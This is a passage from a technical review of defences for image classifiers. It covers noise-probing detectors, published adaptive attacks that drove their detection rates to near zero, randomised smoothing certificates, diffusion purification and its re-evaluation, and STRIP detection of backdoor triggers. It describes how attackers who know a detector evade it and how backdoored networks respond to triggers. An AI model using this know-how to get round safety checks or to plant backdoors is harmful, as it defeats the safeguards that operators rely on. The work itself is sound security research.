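Nearly all these detectors can easily detect attacks on handwritten digits, because attackers have to change digits much more than photographs and the changes appear on a plain background. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a digit needed a perturbation at least 50 times as strong as a photograph did. Gao and colleagues' detector caught every attacked digit at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

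A larger photograph gives the detector more pixels to average over, but it also lets the attacker change each pixel less. Gao and colleagues' detector accepts only one image size, so an operator has to shrink most photographs first. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which would weaken any fine-grained perturbation already in the file.

JPEG compression could cause both missed attacks and false alarms. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, usually more coarsely for fine waves. If the rounding step is 20, a wave of strength 8 disappears and one of strength 12 becomes 20. Compression can therefore erase the fine detail that residual and frequency detectors look for, while the attack may still fool the classifier. Xu, Evans and Qi cite an earlier finding that even very heavy compression undid at most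 30% of FGSM attacks at a budget of 16/255. Compression also leaves faint lines between blocks, which a detector trained on uncompressed pictures might mistake for a perturbation.

None of the detectors' reported results isolate this effect. The closest evidence comes from the deepfake study described earlier. Its detector worked differently, but it raised far more false alarms on heavily compressed images than on lightly compressed ones. Compression can also inflate a detector's score. If the clean images are JPEG files and the attacked ones are not, a detector can score well by recognising the file format, so a fair test has to save both sets in the same way.

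## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

A test against fixed attacks shows only how well a detector recognises attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When researchers have used their knowledge of a detector to design attacks against it, detection rates have usually collapsed, sometimes to below the false alarm rate. Noise probing has done no better than other methods. Roth and colleagues' detector caught 99.1% of PGD images on one network, but other researchers later got every attacked image past it.

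### Why testers assume an informed attacker

Security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a system works. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) traces this assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which the mathematician Claude Shannon restated as "The enemy knows the system". A design can leak through a published paper, a former employee or a copy of the software, perhaps without the owner ever finding out, and it is much harder to replace than a password or key.

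An attacker can know the type and strength of a detector's random noise, but not the values the detector will draw for a particular image. In informed tests of noise probing, the attacker therefore usually knows the classifier, the detector and the kind of noise, and has to find a perturbation that works for most draws.

In a fixed-attack test, researchers make images that fool the classifier and count how many the detector flags. In an informed test, they make new images for each detector, and the attack succeeds on an image only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector does not flag it.

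A failed attack in an informed test is hard to interpret because the detector may be robust or the researchers may have designed a poor attack. The detection rate is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower. A successful attack does show that the detector is vulnerable at that budget.

### One detector in three informed tests

Roth and colleagues tested their method against an informed attacker, using images made to keep their wrong labels under noise. Hosseini and colleagues then tested the method on another network, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested it again with the original code. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

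| Tested by | Attack | Network | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Fixed | WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Roth and colleagues | Informed | WideResNet | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| Roth and colleagues | Informed | 7-layer | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| Roth and colleagues | Informed | 4-layer | 81.3% | 4.1% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Fixed | ResNet-56 | Up to 99.9% | 5% |
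| Hosseini and colleagues | Informed | ResNet-56 | At most 2.2% | 5% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Informed | WideResNet | 0% | Above 0% |

Roth and colleagues claimed that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade their detector, but their own figures already look weaker than that. On the WideResNet, more than a quarter of the attacked images went undetected, and the false alarm rate was over 20 times higher than in the fixed test. If 100 of 10,000 images carried an attack, the detector would raise about 71 correct alarms and 446 false ones. Even so, correcting the labels raised accuracy under attack from 2.8% to 56.0%.

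The later attacks did so much better because they targeted both signals the detector measures, overconfidence and sensitivity to noise. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the original informed test targeted only sensitivity, so the classifier was still suspiciously confident about its images. When the later attacks targeted only overconfidence, the detector caught 17% of the images using one source of noise and 10% using ten. (With more sources, the threshold for each must be more lenient to keep the false alarm rate constant.) The detector caught none of the images from attacks that targeted both signals.

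Hosseini and colleagues also reran an attack similar to the original informed one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught between 48.8% and 88.2% of those images, depending on the strength of the noise. Their own attack produced images whose logits resembled those of clean images, both with and without noise. The detector caught none of these images at the two highest noise strengths.

A detection rate of 2.2% at 5% false alarms means that the attacked images looked more normal to the detector than clean ones did, which suggests that a defender could retrain it to recognise them. Hosseini and colleagues tried this by replacing the statistical test with a small neural network that takes the same logits as input, and training it on images from their attack. The network caught 62.7% of new images from that attack at 5% false alarms, but only 1.7% once they adapted the attack to the retrained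 detector. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the corresponding figures were 83.1% and 2.9%.

### Fragility under noise

The fixed-attack results support Roth and colleagues' conjecture that common attacks find perturbations that noise easily disrupts. When Hosseini and colleagues added noise to images from a fixed attack, the true class became the most probable one on average within a certain range of noise strengths. This never happened with images from their own attack, which were almost as stable under noise as clean images and no longer showed the adversarial cone.

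Both attacks had the same budget and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. Perturbations that are fragile under noise and ones that are stable therefore both exist within the same small distance of an image. Which kind an attack finds depends on how it searches, and common attacks find fragile ones.

Hosseini and colleagues go further and conclude that no statistics of the logits can be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence is too narrow to establish this, since they tested one network, one image collection and a small detector. Tramèr and colleagues note that their own attack would probably fail against noise probing on an adversarially trained network, because such networks make it hard for an attacker to imitate the logits of another class. They leave open whether a different attack would succeed. A test on such a network would also have to separate the detector's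 contribution from the network's own robustness.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Other detectors had already failed in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attack that wasn't adapted to the detector, because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. One had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from their own attack, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

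Informed attacks evaded all ten detectors. The last column of the table compares the average L2 size of the perturbation an informed attacker needed with the size needed against the unprotected classifier.

| What the detector uses | Images | Detection of a fixed attack | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for attacked images | Digits | 98.5% | 1.1 times as large |
| A second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 1.3 times as large |
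| Random changes inside the network | Digits | 75% | 1.8 times as large |
| Random changes inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 5 times as large |

Several of the signals depended on the dataset. One detector used a clear statistical difference between clean and attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in clean digits and which attacks make slightly positive. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. Another detector checked whether an image's features were typical of its class, but on CIFAR-10, attacked images looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time.

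The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did not include the residual and frequency detectors described in the previous section, but two of their findings are relevant to them. They concluded that detectors working directly on pixel values were too simple to withstand strong attacks. They also tested blurring, which undid 80% of fixed attacks on digits. An attacker who knew about the blurring needed no larger a perturbation than without it, because blurring works like one more layer of the network. Feature Squeezing has a similar weakness. Roth and colleagues note that its developers tested it against informed attacks only on handwritten digits, and found that it was not immune.

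### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers responded to these failures by testing more of their new defences against informed attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

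In the original papers, tests in which the attacker knew the defence often reused an attack that had broken an earlier one. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence using existing techniques, and these were usually simpler than the attacks its developers had tried.

Two of the thirteen were noise-probing detectors, one from Roth and colleagues and the other from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. The second combines noise with a count of the steps a gradient attack needs to change the label. It uses both because an earlier defence had relied on noise alone. Another team broke that defence with images that were stable under noise, but counting steps would have caught them because they were too far from the decision boundary.

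*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* included a test in which the attacker knew the detector, but two versions of the attack gave suspiciously different results. They succeeded 8.5% and over 32% of the time, although they normally perform within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that the attack left out a standard part of PGD. The detector used the same non-standard version of PGD to count steps, so the omission had probably weakened the defence as well as the test.

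The detector was based on the assumption that no attacked image could both withstand noise and lie close enough to a decision boundary to pass the step-count test. Tramèr and colleagues routinely found such images. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images. They did not test whether a corrected version of the detector would resist attacks better.

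### Partial benefits

The detector that did best in the 2017 study uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, and flags an image if repeated runs disagree. It is therefore closely related to noise probing. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. A revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed perturbations with an average L2 size of 1.1, about five times the usual size.

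Carlini and Wagner called the dropout-based detector the only one of the ten they tested that was "not completely broken", and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They reasoned that an attacker who cannot predict the random changes faces nearly the same problem as one who cannot see the network at all. On CIFAR-10, people still could not see the perturbations that evaded the detector, so the practical gain was limited. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbations' L2 size of 1.1 is also well below the 1.74 allowed by a limit of 8/255 per pixel value.

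Tramèr and colleagues likewise say they don't mean to dismiss the techniques behind the thirteen defences, some versions of which may improve robustness. They had expected one defence, which trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images, to withstand their attacks. At 5% false alarms, they lowered the accuracy of one form of it from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%, and they doubted that anyone could lower the defence's accuracy much further. But ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37% without a detector.

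### Attackers who know less

Full knowledge may be the wrong assumption for some systems, since nobody has documented a real attacker who computed gradients against an image classifier, let alone against its detector. If a company keeps its network private and never mentions that it has a detector, a test that assumes the attacker knows both may be far too pessimistic.

Carlini and Wagner also found that hiding the trained detector gave little protection when the attacker knew its design. In these tests, the attacker knew what type of detector was in use and how it had been trained, but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute and create images that fool it, some of which may transfer to the real detector. Against the dropout detector on handwritten digits, 90% of the images transferred, and 98% did when the perturbation was made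 15% larger. Against the detector with an extra class, 98% transferred, the same share as with no detector, and the perturbations were only 4% larger.

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, studied attackers who know even less. They tested nine defences, including Roth and colleagues' detector, on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of small clothing images, to find out whether an attacker who did not know about the noise test could still get past it by learning from the system's answers. The weaker attacker had the training data but could not query the system. The stronger one had between 1% and 100% of the training data and could submit images and see the resulting labels.

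Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each of nine defences raised the share of attacked images that a system handled correctly. For seven of them, the gain was less than 25 percentage points. The nine work in very different ways, so this result is weak evidence about noise probing in particular. A small gain is also not always a failure, because if an attack fails on 85% of images without a defence, no defence can add more than 15 points. Mahmood and colleagues would count a gain of 10 points in that case as good.

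They left out attacks that rely only on queries, because earlier work suggested that adding a little random noise to the input may stop them. This supports using noise against attackers who can only query the model, but tests in which the attacker knows the detector don't represent that type of attacker. They also warn against assuming that a defence which survives a white-box attack will survive a black-box one, because gradient masking stops only attacks that use gradients.

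Testing against attackers who know the detector is useful even if most real attackers do not, because it measures how much protection remains if the detector becomes known. Results from fixed attacks apply only while it stays secret. An operator who relies on those results needs some reason to think that the detector will stay secret or that attackers will not bother to adapt to it.

### Detectors published in 2026

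The main results in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) come from tests in which the attacker knows the detector. The detector is a second network, the verifier, which takes the same image as the classifier and checks whether the classifier's label is plausible. Its training includes images designed to fool both networks. The detector uses no random noise.

The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, averaged over three training runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of objects and animals. The L∞ attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the L2 attack is a version of Carlini-Wagner with a budget of 3.0.

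| Images | Informed L∞ attack | Informed L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The L∞ rates hardly changed under two other informed attacks that the verifier was not trained on. They are low compared with the rates above 90% in fixed-attack tests, but far above the 2.9% that Hosseini and colleagues measured after 25 rounds of retraining. The verifier may do better because it takes the whole image as input, whereas their detector used only the logits of a network that the attacker could control. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute most of the verifier's advantage over the other detectors in their comparison to its training against informed attacks.

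That protection did not carry over to the L2 attack on the two small-image datasets, perhaps partly because of the size of the budget. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 3.0 allows considerably larger changes than an L∞ budget of 8/255. The verifier did better against the L2 attack on STL-10, whose original images are 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 5.2.

Other recent detectors have also moved away from random noise. GraphRectify, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe, represents a network's internal features as a graph so that a detector built for one network design can work with another. The detector for vision-language models mentioned earlier is closer to noise probing, but it measures responses to three chosen alterations of the image.

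### What a convincing test includes

Carlini and Wagner's recommendations for testing detectors still serve as a checklist. They advise developers to test against strong attacks instead of relying on FGSM or JSMA, to show that the detector withstands an attacker who knows how it works, and to use more than handwritten digits. Developers should also report detection rates together with false alarm rates, preferably including the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and release their code, which the developers of seven of the ten detectors the pair tested had not done.

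Tramèr and colleagues add that researchers have to design the attack for each defence by hand. Someone can build a weak defence that stops any given attack, so surviving a list of published attacks proves little. AutoAttack doesn't solve this problem, since it can't be applied directly to many detectors. On two of the four defences that both Tramèr's team and the AutoAttack team examined, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while a tailored attack broke the defence completely. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving results from fixed attacks to an appendix.

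Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report no test of the most important claim in their 2026 radiology study, which is that an attacker cannot design an attack around their detector. Their average detection rate of 94.8% comes entirely from fixed attacks. The detector relies on sensitivity to noise, one of the two signals in Roth and colleagues' method, and informed attackers have already produced CIFAR-10 images that lack this sensitivity. Medical scans may be harder to attack in this way, but the study gives no evidence that they are.

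## Repairing the prediction: randomised smoothing and diffusion purification

A system can also use noise to label an image correctly without deciding whether somebody has tampered with it. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, but only for small perturbations. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model. It seemed to withstand larger perturbations, but its accuracy fell sharply when researchers tested it with better attacks.

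### The vote and its radius

The vote uses the same kind of noisy copies as noise probing, made by adding Gaussian noise of strength σ. Roth and colleagues' label correction also uses such copies but offers no guarantee.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker must move an image to change the result of the vote. If the winning label has a probability p_A among the noisy copies and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the winner:

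R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the function used earlier to convert an error rate under noise into a distance. In practice, the system uses a lower bound for p_A and assumes that all remaining votes go to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and at least 99% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. At 99.9% the radius would be 0.77, and at 60% it would be 0.06.

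Cohen and colleagues based the proof on the worst case. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into another class. Of all the classifiers that start with 99% of the votes for "cat", the one that would lose the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, and a perturbation of size 0.5 would cut the share of "cat" votes from 99% to 63%. Every other classifier with the same starting share would keep at least 63%.

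Ford and colleagues also assumed a flat boundary, but only as an approximation. In the smoothing proof, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network.

We can't prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the network might have that flat boundary. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's labels, so any benefit for deep networks depends on their nonlinearity, as it does in noise probing.

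The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. It also ensures only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can have a large radius. To get the labels right, the network has to recognise very noisy pictures (noise of strength 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels), so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

### Abstaining when the vote is close

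Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a deep network, so the system estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays just below 100%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a label without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

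The system abstains if the two leading labels have similar numbers of votes. With 100 copies split between two labels, the winner needs at least 67 votes to keep the risk of a wrong call at 0.1%. On clean ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Abstention is a simple form of detection, since it flags attacked images whose votes end up close to a tie. The 12%, 4% and 1% are then its false alarm rates. Using more copies reduces false alarms, but it also lets the system settle close votes in favour of a wrong label. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues warn that a perturbation slightly smaller than R may be enough to bring the vote close to a tie.

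An operator could also use the certificate as a detector by flagging every image whose radius is smaller than the attacker's assumed budget. For example, if an incoming image has a radius of 0.58 and an attacker has changed it by less than that, the original image lies within the radius and must have the same label, so the attack has not changed the prediction. The rule therefore catches every attack within the budget that changes the smoothed label, apart from the small chance of a faulty certificate. But it also flags every clean image with a radius below the budget.

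### Better certificates with a denoiser

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius, including attacks not yet invented.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) improved these figures without training a special classifier. Its method, a form of denoised smoothing, passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model and then an ordinary classifier. The voting and certification procedures stay the same, because the denoiser and classifier together count as one network in Cohen and colleagues' proof.

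A diffusion model fades the image as it adds noise, multiplying the pixel values by √α, whereas smoothing leaves them at full strength. The system therefore looks for the step of the diffusion process with the right ratio of noise to image:

σ² = (1 − α) / α

For example, a noise strength of 0.5 matches the step where α is 0.8. The system multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8 and uses the model to estimate the clean picture.

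Diffusion models usually take many denoising steps to generate an image, but Carlini and colleagues use only one, which gave higher accuracy. They suggest that the model already has all the available information at the first step, and that further steps can only lose some of it by adding new noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The middle column gives the best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list for each radius.

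| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoiser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results for radii up to 2, but in their own figures an earlier method was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. The improvement at smaller radii is large, though some of it may come from the classifier rather than the denoiser. The classifier has 305 million weights and reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean images, and their system used extra training data that the earlier methods did not.

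Certifying a larger radius also lowers clean accuracy because it requires stronger noise. Clean accuracy was 82.8% for the system with the best result at radius 0.5 and 60.0% for the one used at radii 2 and 3.

When Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier, their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 65.5%, up from Cohen and colleagues' 43%. At radius 1.0 it was 35.5%, up from 22% but below the 39.8% of the best earlier method. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the denoiser and reports better certified results than eight other methods. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation of diffusion-based smoothing to tasks other than classification.

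### Perturbations outside the certificate

A radius of 1.0 allows only a small change per pixel when the change is spread over a picture. Cohen and colleagues calculate that it would allow a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels or 8 levels in each of 1,000.

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of a third of a brightness level, and a radius of 3.0 covers just under two levels. The common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 size of up to 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table. Some perturbations of that size will not change the vote, but we cannot identify them from the certificate.

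Higher resolution doesn't close this gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, which permits larger radii, but the L2 size of an L∞ budget also grows with resolution.

Patches are further outside the L2 range that smoothing can certify. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of such a picture, but if it changes each colour value by half the brightness range, its L2 size is 43. Even a warp that shifts a 200-pixel black-and-white edge by one pixel produces an L2 change of about 24. Patches and image transformations need their own certificates, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites several versions of smoothing designed for them.

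Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, write that certified radii are still typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see, and that smoothing requires a lot of extra computation. Their attacks on commercial models that answer questions about images mostly used a budget of 8/255. Ruling out such attacks would require much larger certified radii than those in the table.

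### Adding noise and removing it again

Purification gives up the guarantee in the hope of resisting larger perturbations. The best-known version, DiffPure, comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure runs a diffusion model's noising process part of the way forward on the incoming image x, using random noise η:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

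Diffusion purification then uses the learned denoiser to reverse the noising in small steps until it has a clean-looking picture for the classifier. Unlike Carlini and colleagues' denoiser, it adds a little fresh noise along the way. It needs no examples of attacks and works with an existing classifier.

The noise can be much stronger than the perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a process with 1,000 noising steps, and α is about 0.90 after 100 of them. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels relative to the image. An attack with a budget of 8/255 changes pixel values by at most eight levels.

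Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise this way never moves the distribution of attacked images further from that of clean ones. However, the noise also makes pictures of different classes more alike, and enough of it makes a cat indistinguishable from a dog. The denoiser then generates the missing detail and may turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

Nie and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean original. The limit is smallest with no noise and grows with the amount of noise, so it reflects the harm noise does but not its benefit. Researchers therefore have to find the right amount by experiment. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues ran the process for 10% of its full length against L∞ attacks but needed 15% for warped images. Lee and Kim found that as the number of steps increased from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell steadily,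 while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

Some later methods try to reduce this trade-off. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes how they use the incoming image to guide the denoiser, so that the purified image stays similar to it. The incoming image also contains the perturbation, so this guidance could bring some of it back.

### The first results and the re-evaluation

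DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% and the best comparable network reached 37.89%.

DiffPure also seemed to cope with different kinds of attack. In another CIFAR-10 test, a classifier using DiffPure correctly labelled 55.0% of warped images. A network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks labelled only 4.8% correctly, because its training covered only that kind of perturbation.

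Nie and colleagues had tried to test the purifier against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker needs a gradient that runs back through the classifier and then through every denoising step, but storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues therefore reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which is exact in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice. Tests of other purifiers had used a crude approximation of the purifier's gradient.

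Lee and Kim instead calculated gradients directly through the purifier or, when memory ran out, through a version with fewer denoising steps. They averaged the gradients over several random runs because the purifier adds different noise each time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a guided purifier, and ADP is an earlier method closely related to diffusion.

| Purifier | Earlier way of estimating gradients | Lee and Kim |
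|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |

DiffPure's measured accuracy also depended on the attack. Even with the improved gradients, it was 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 percentage points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack's standard settings suit networks that always give the same answer to the same image, so they are a poor test of a randomised defence like DiffPure.

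Guidance made GDMP weaker against Lee and Kim's attack. Without guidance, its accuracy was 87.70% on clean images and 38.44% under attack. With the form of guidance that best preserved clean accuracy, it was 93.75% on clean images and 6.88% under attack. Guidance presumably preserved much of the perturbation by keeping the picture similar to the incoming image.

DiffPure did much better on ImageNet in the re-evaluation, with an accuracy of 38.71% at 4/255, close to the original figure. But Lee and Kim ran PGD for only 20 steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so a longer attack might lower the accuracy further.

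Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger purifier. It cleans the image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and takes a vote over ten runs. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained network of the same design reached 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet the purifier did better, with 42.15% against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

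Putting a purifier in front of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy on attacked images from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved accuracy, but they relied on the weaker gradient estimates. Their result on warped images also relied on those estimates.

*DiffAttack* (2023), which presents another attack designed for diffusion purifiers, gives similar reasons why earlier tests failed. Gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control over a long chain of steps, calculating them takes too much memory, and the randomness hides the effect of any single change. Together, these problems have much the same effect as gradient masking.

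Purification may still be useful against attackers who cannot calculate gradients. Lee and Kim's purifier achieved 89.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, compared with 90.16% on clean images. But an attacker who can test images privately can try several variants and use one that works, which Zhang and colleagues note is possible even when a defence stops 95% of attempts.

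### Detectors built on diffusion models

To get past a detector that flags any image whose label changes after purification, an attacker needs an image that gets the same wrong label before and after purification. Lee and Kim measured only the label after purification, so their results don't show how much harder it would be to make such an image.

Other detectors skip the cleaned picture and use the diffusion model's score. This is a different quantity from a classifier's scores: it gives the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more typical of the training pictures. It follows from the denoiser's best estimate of the clean image:

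score = (denoised image − noisy image) / σ²

For a noisy pixel with the value 0.60, a denoiser estimate of 0.50 and a σ of 0.1 give a score of −10, which means the pixel should be darker. Random noise can obscure a faint perturbation at a single noise strength, so the expected perturbation score is the average of one image's scores over many noise strengths. The detector compares this average with those of clean images. It needs a model of normal pictures but not of any particular attack.

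Attacks that use generative models are a difficult case for this approach. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that their more natural-looking perturbations are harder to find with existing detectors. Diff-PGD, one of the attacks it names, uses a diffusion model, so a detector built on a similar model may treat its images as typical. An attacker who knows about the detector could also include its score in the search for a perturbation. The score comes from the same kind of network as the purifier, and Lee and Kim have shown that an attacker can calculate useful gradients through such a network.

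## Tests against poisoned data and backdoors

Disturbing an image tends to change the network's prediction more easily for a typical adversarial example than for a clean image. Predictions for images with a strong backdoor trigger are more stable than those for clean images, because the network has learned to respond to the trigger whatever else the image shows.

A detector that flags images whose predictions change under noise would treat an image with a backdoor trigger as exceptionally clean, because its prediction is unusually stable. Detecting triggers requires flagging that stability instead, so an operator worried about both adversarial perturbations and backdoors needs both tests.

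### What there is to measure

Noise analysis cannot detect an attack that only flips labels, because the attack adds no noise to the images. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", purifying the image does not correct the label.

The faint noise in clean-label poisons and unlearnable images is only in the training set, so a detector has to look for it there. Nearly every picture in an effective set of unlearnable images carries the noise, so a defender has few clean images to compare them with.

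Triggers, visible or not, give a detector more to examine because they also appear in the images submitted to the classifier. Even a trigger that barely changes the pixels or the frequency spectrum has to produce a strong response in the network, which a detector can try to measure.

### Blending images to expose a trigger

The best-known test of this response comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, whose title stands for "strong intentional perturbation". STRIP checks each incoming image in four steps:

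1. It draws clean images at random from a small collection that the defender has kept aside. The main tests used 100.
2. It blends each of them with a copy of the incoming image, so that both pictures are visible.
3. It runs the blends through the classifier and calculates the entropy of each set of class probabilities.
4. It averages these entropies and flags the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

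Blending an image with a second, randomly chosen picture is a strong disturbance, but it is not random noise in the narrow sense, because the second picture has edges, textures and objects. The disturbance has to be strong because most clean images keep their labels under faint noise, as triggered images do, so the triggered images would not stand out.

The entropy formula is the same as the one used earlier for brightness levels, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, but pᵢ is now the probability of class i. With two classes, the entropy is 0 if the classifier gives one class 100% and 1 if it gives each class 50%. The invented figures below are for a picture of a cat, first clean and then with a trigger for "dog".

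| Blended with | Clean: cat / dog | Entropy | Triggered: cat / dog | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 60% / 40% | 0.97 | 1% / 99% | 0.08 |
| Picture 2 | 30% / 70% | 0.88 | 2% / 98% | 0.14 |
| Picture 3 | 90% / 10% | 0.47 | 1% / 99% | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.77 | | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.3 would flag the triggered picture and pass the clean one.

Gao and colleagues explain STRIP by saying that the labels of clean blends vary while those of triggered blends stay the same. Their formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, which is slightly different. If a classifier were 99% sure of "cat" for half the blends and 99% sure of "dog" for the rest, the average entropy would be only 0.08, and STRIP would flag the image even though its label kept changing. STRIP therefore relies on blends that confuse the classifier, as they evidently did in the tests.

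The defender needs no triggered images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues measured the entropies of clean images, assumed a normal distribution and chose the value below which 1% of clean images should fall. At this intended false alarm rate, STRIP caught 98.15% of handwritten digits with a small square in the corner. It caught every triggered image in the other four tests, which used a heart shape on digits, two triggers on CIFAR-10 and one on road signs. The paper claims that STRIP misses fewer than 1% of triggered images, which is true on average, but it missed 1.85% of those with the square.

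STRIP also detected triggers that are hard to see or very large. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 99.9% of images whose trigger was 90% transparent. It perfectly separated clean images from ones with a faint cartoon cat laid over the whole picture, although the entropy ranges nearly touched, with the lowest clean image at 0.0035 and the highest triggered image at 0.0024. In a test on a smaller network, the network no longer gave the attacker's label to most of the triggered images that STRIP missed.

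### Triggers that blending misses

STRIP is designed for triggers that work on any image. Gao and colleagues accept that it is not effective against triggers that work only on images from certain classes. Blending in a picture from another class can weaken the effect of such a trigger. They built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that made the model label triggered images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference.

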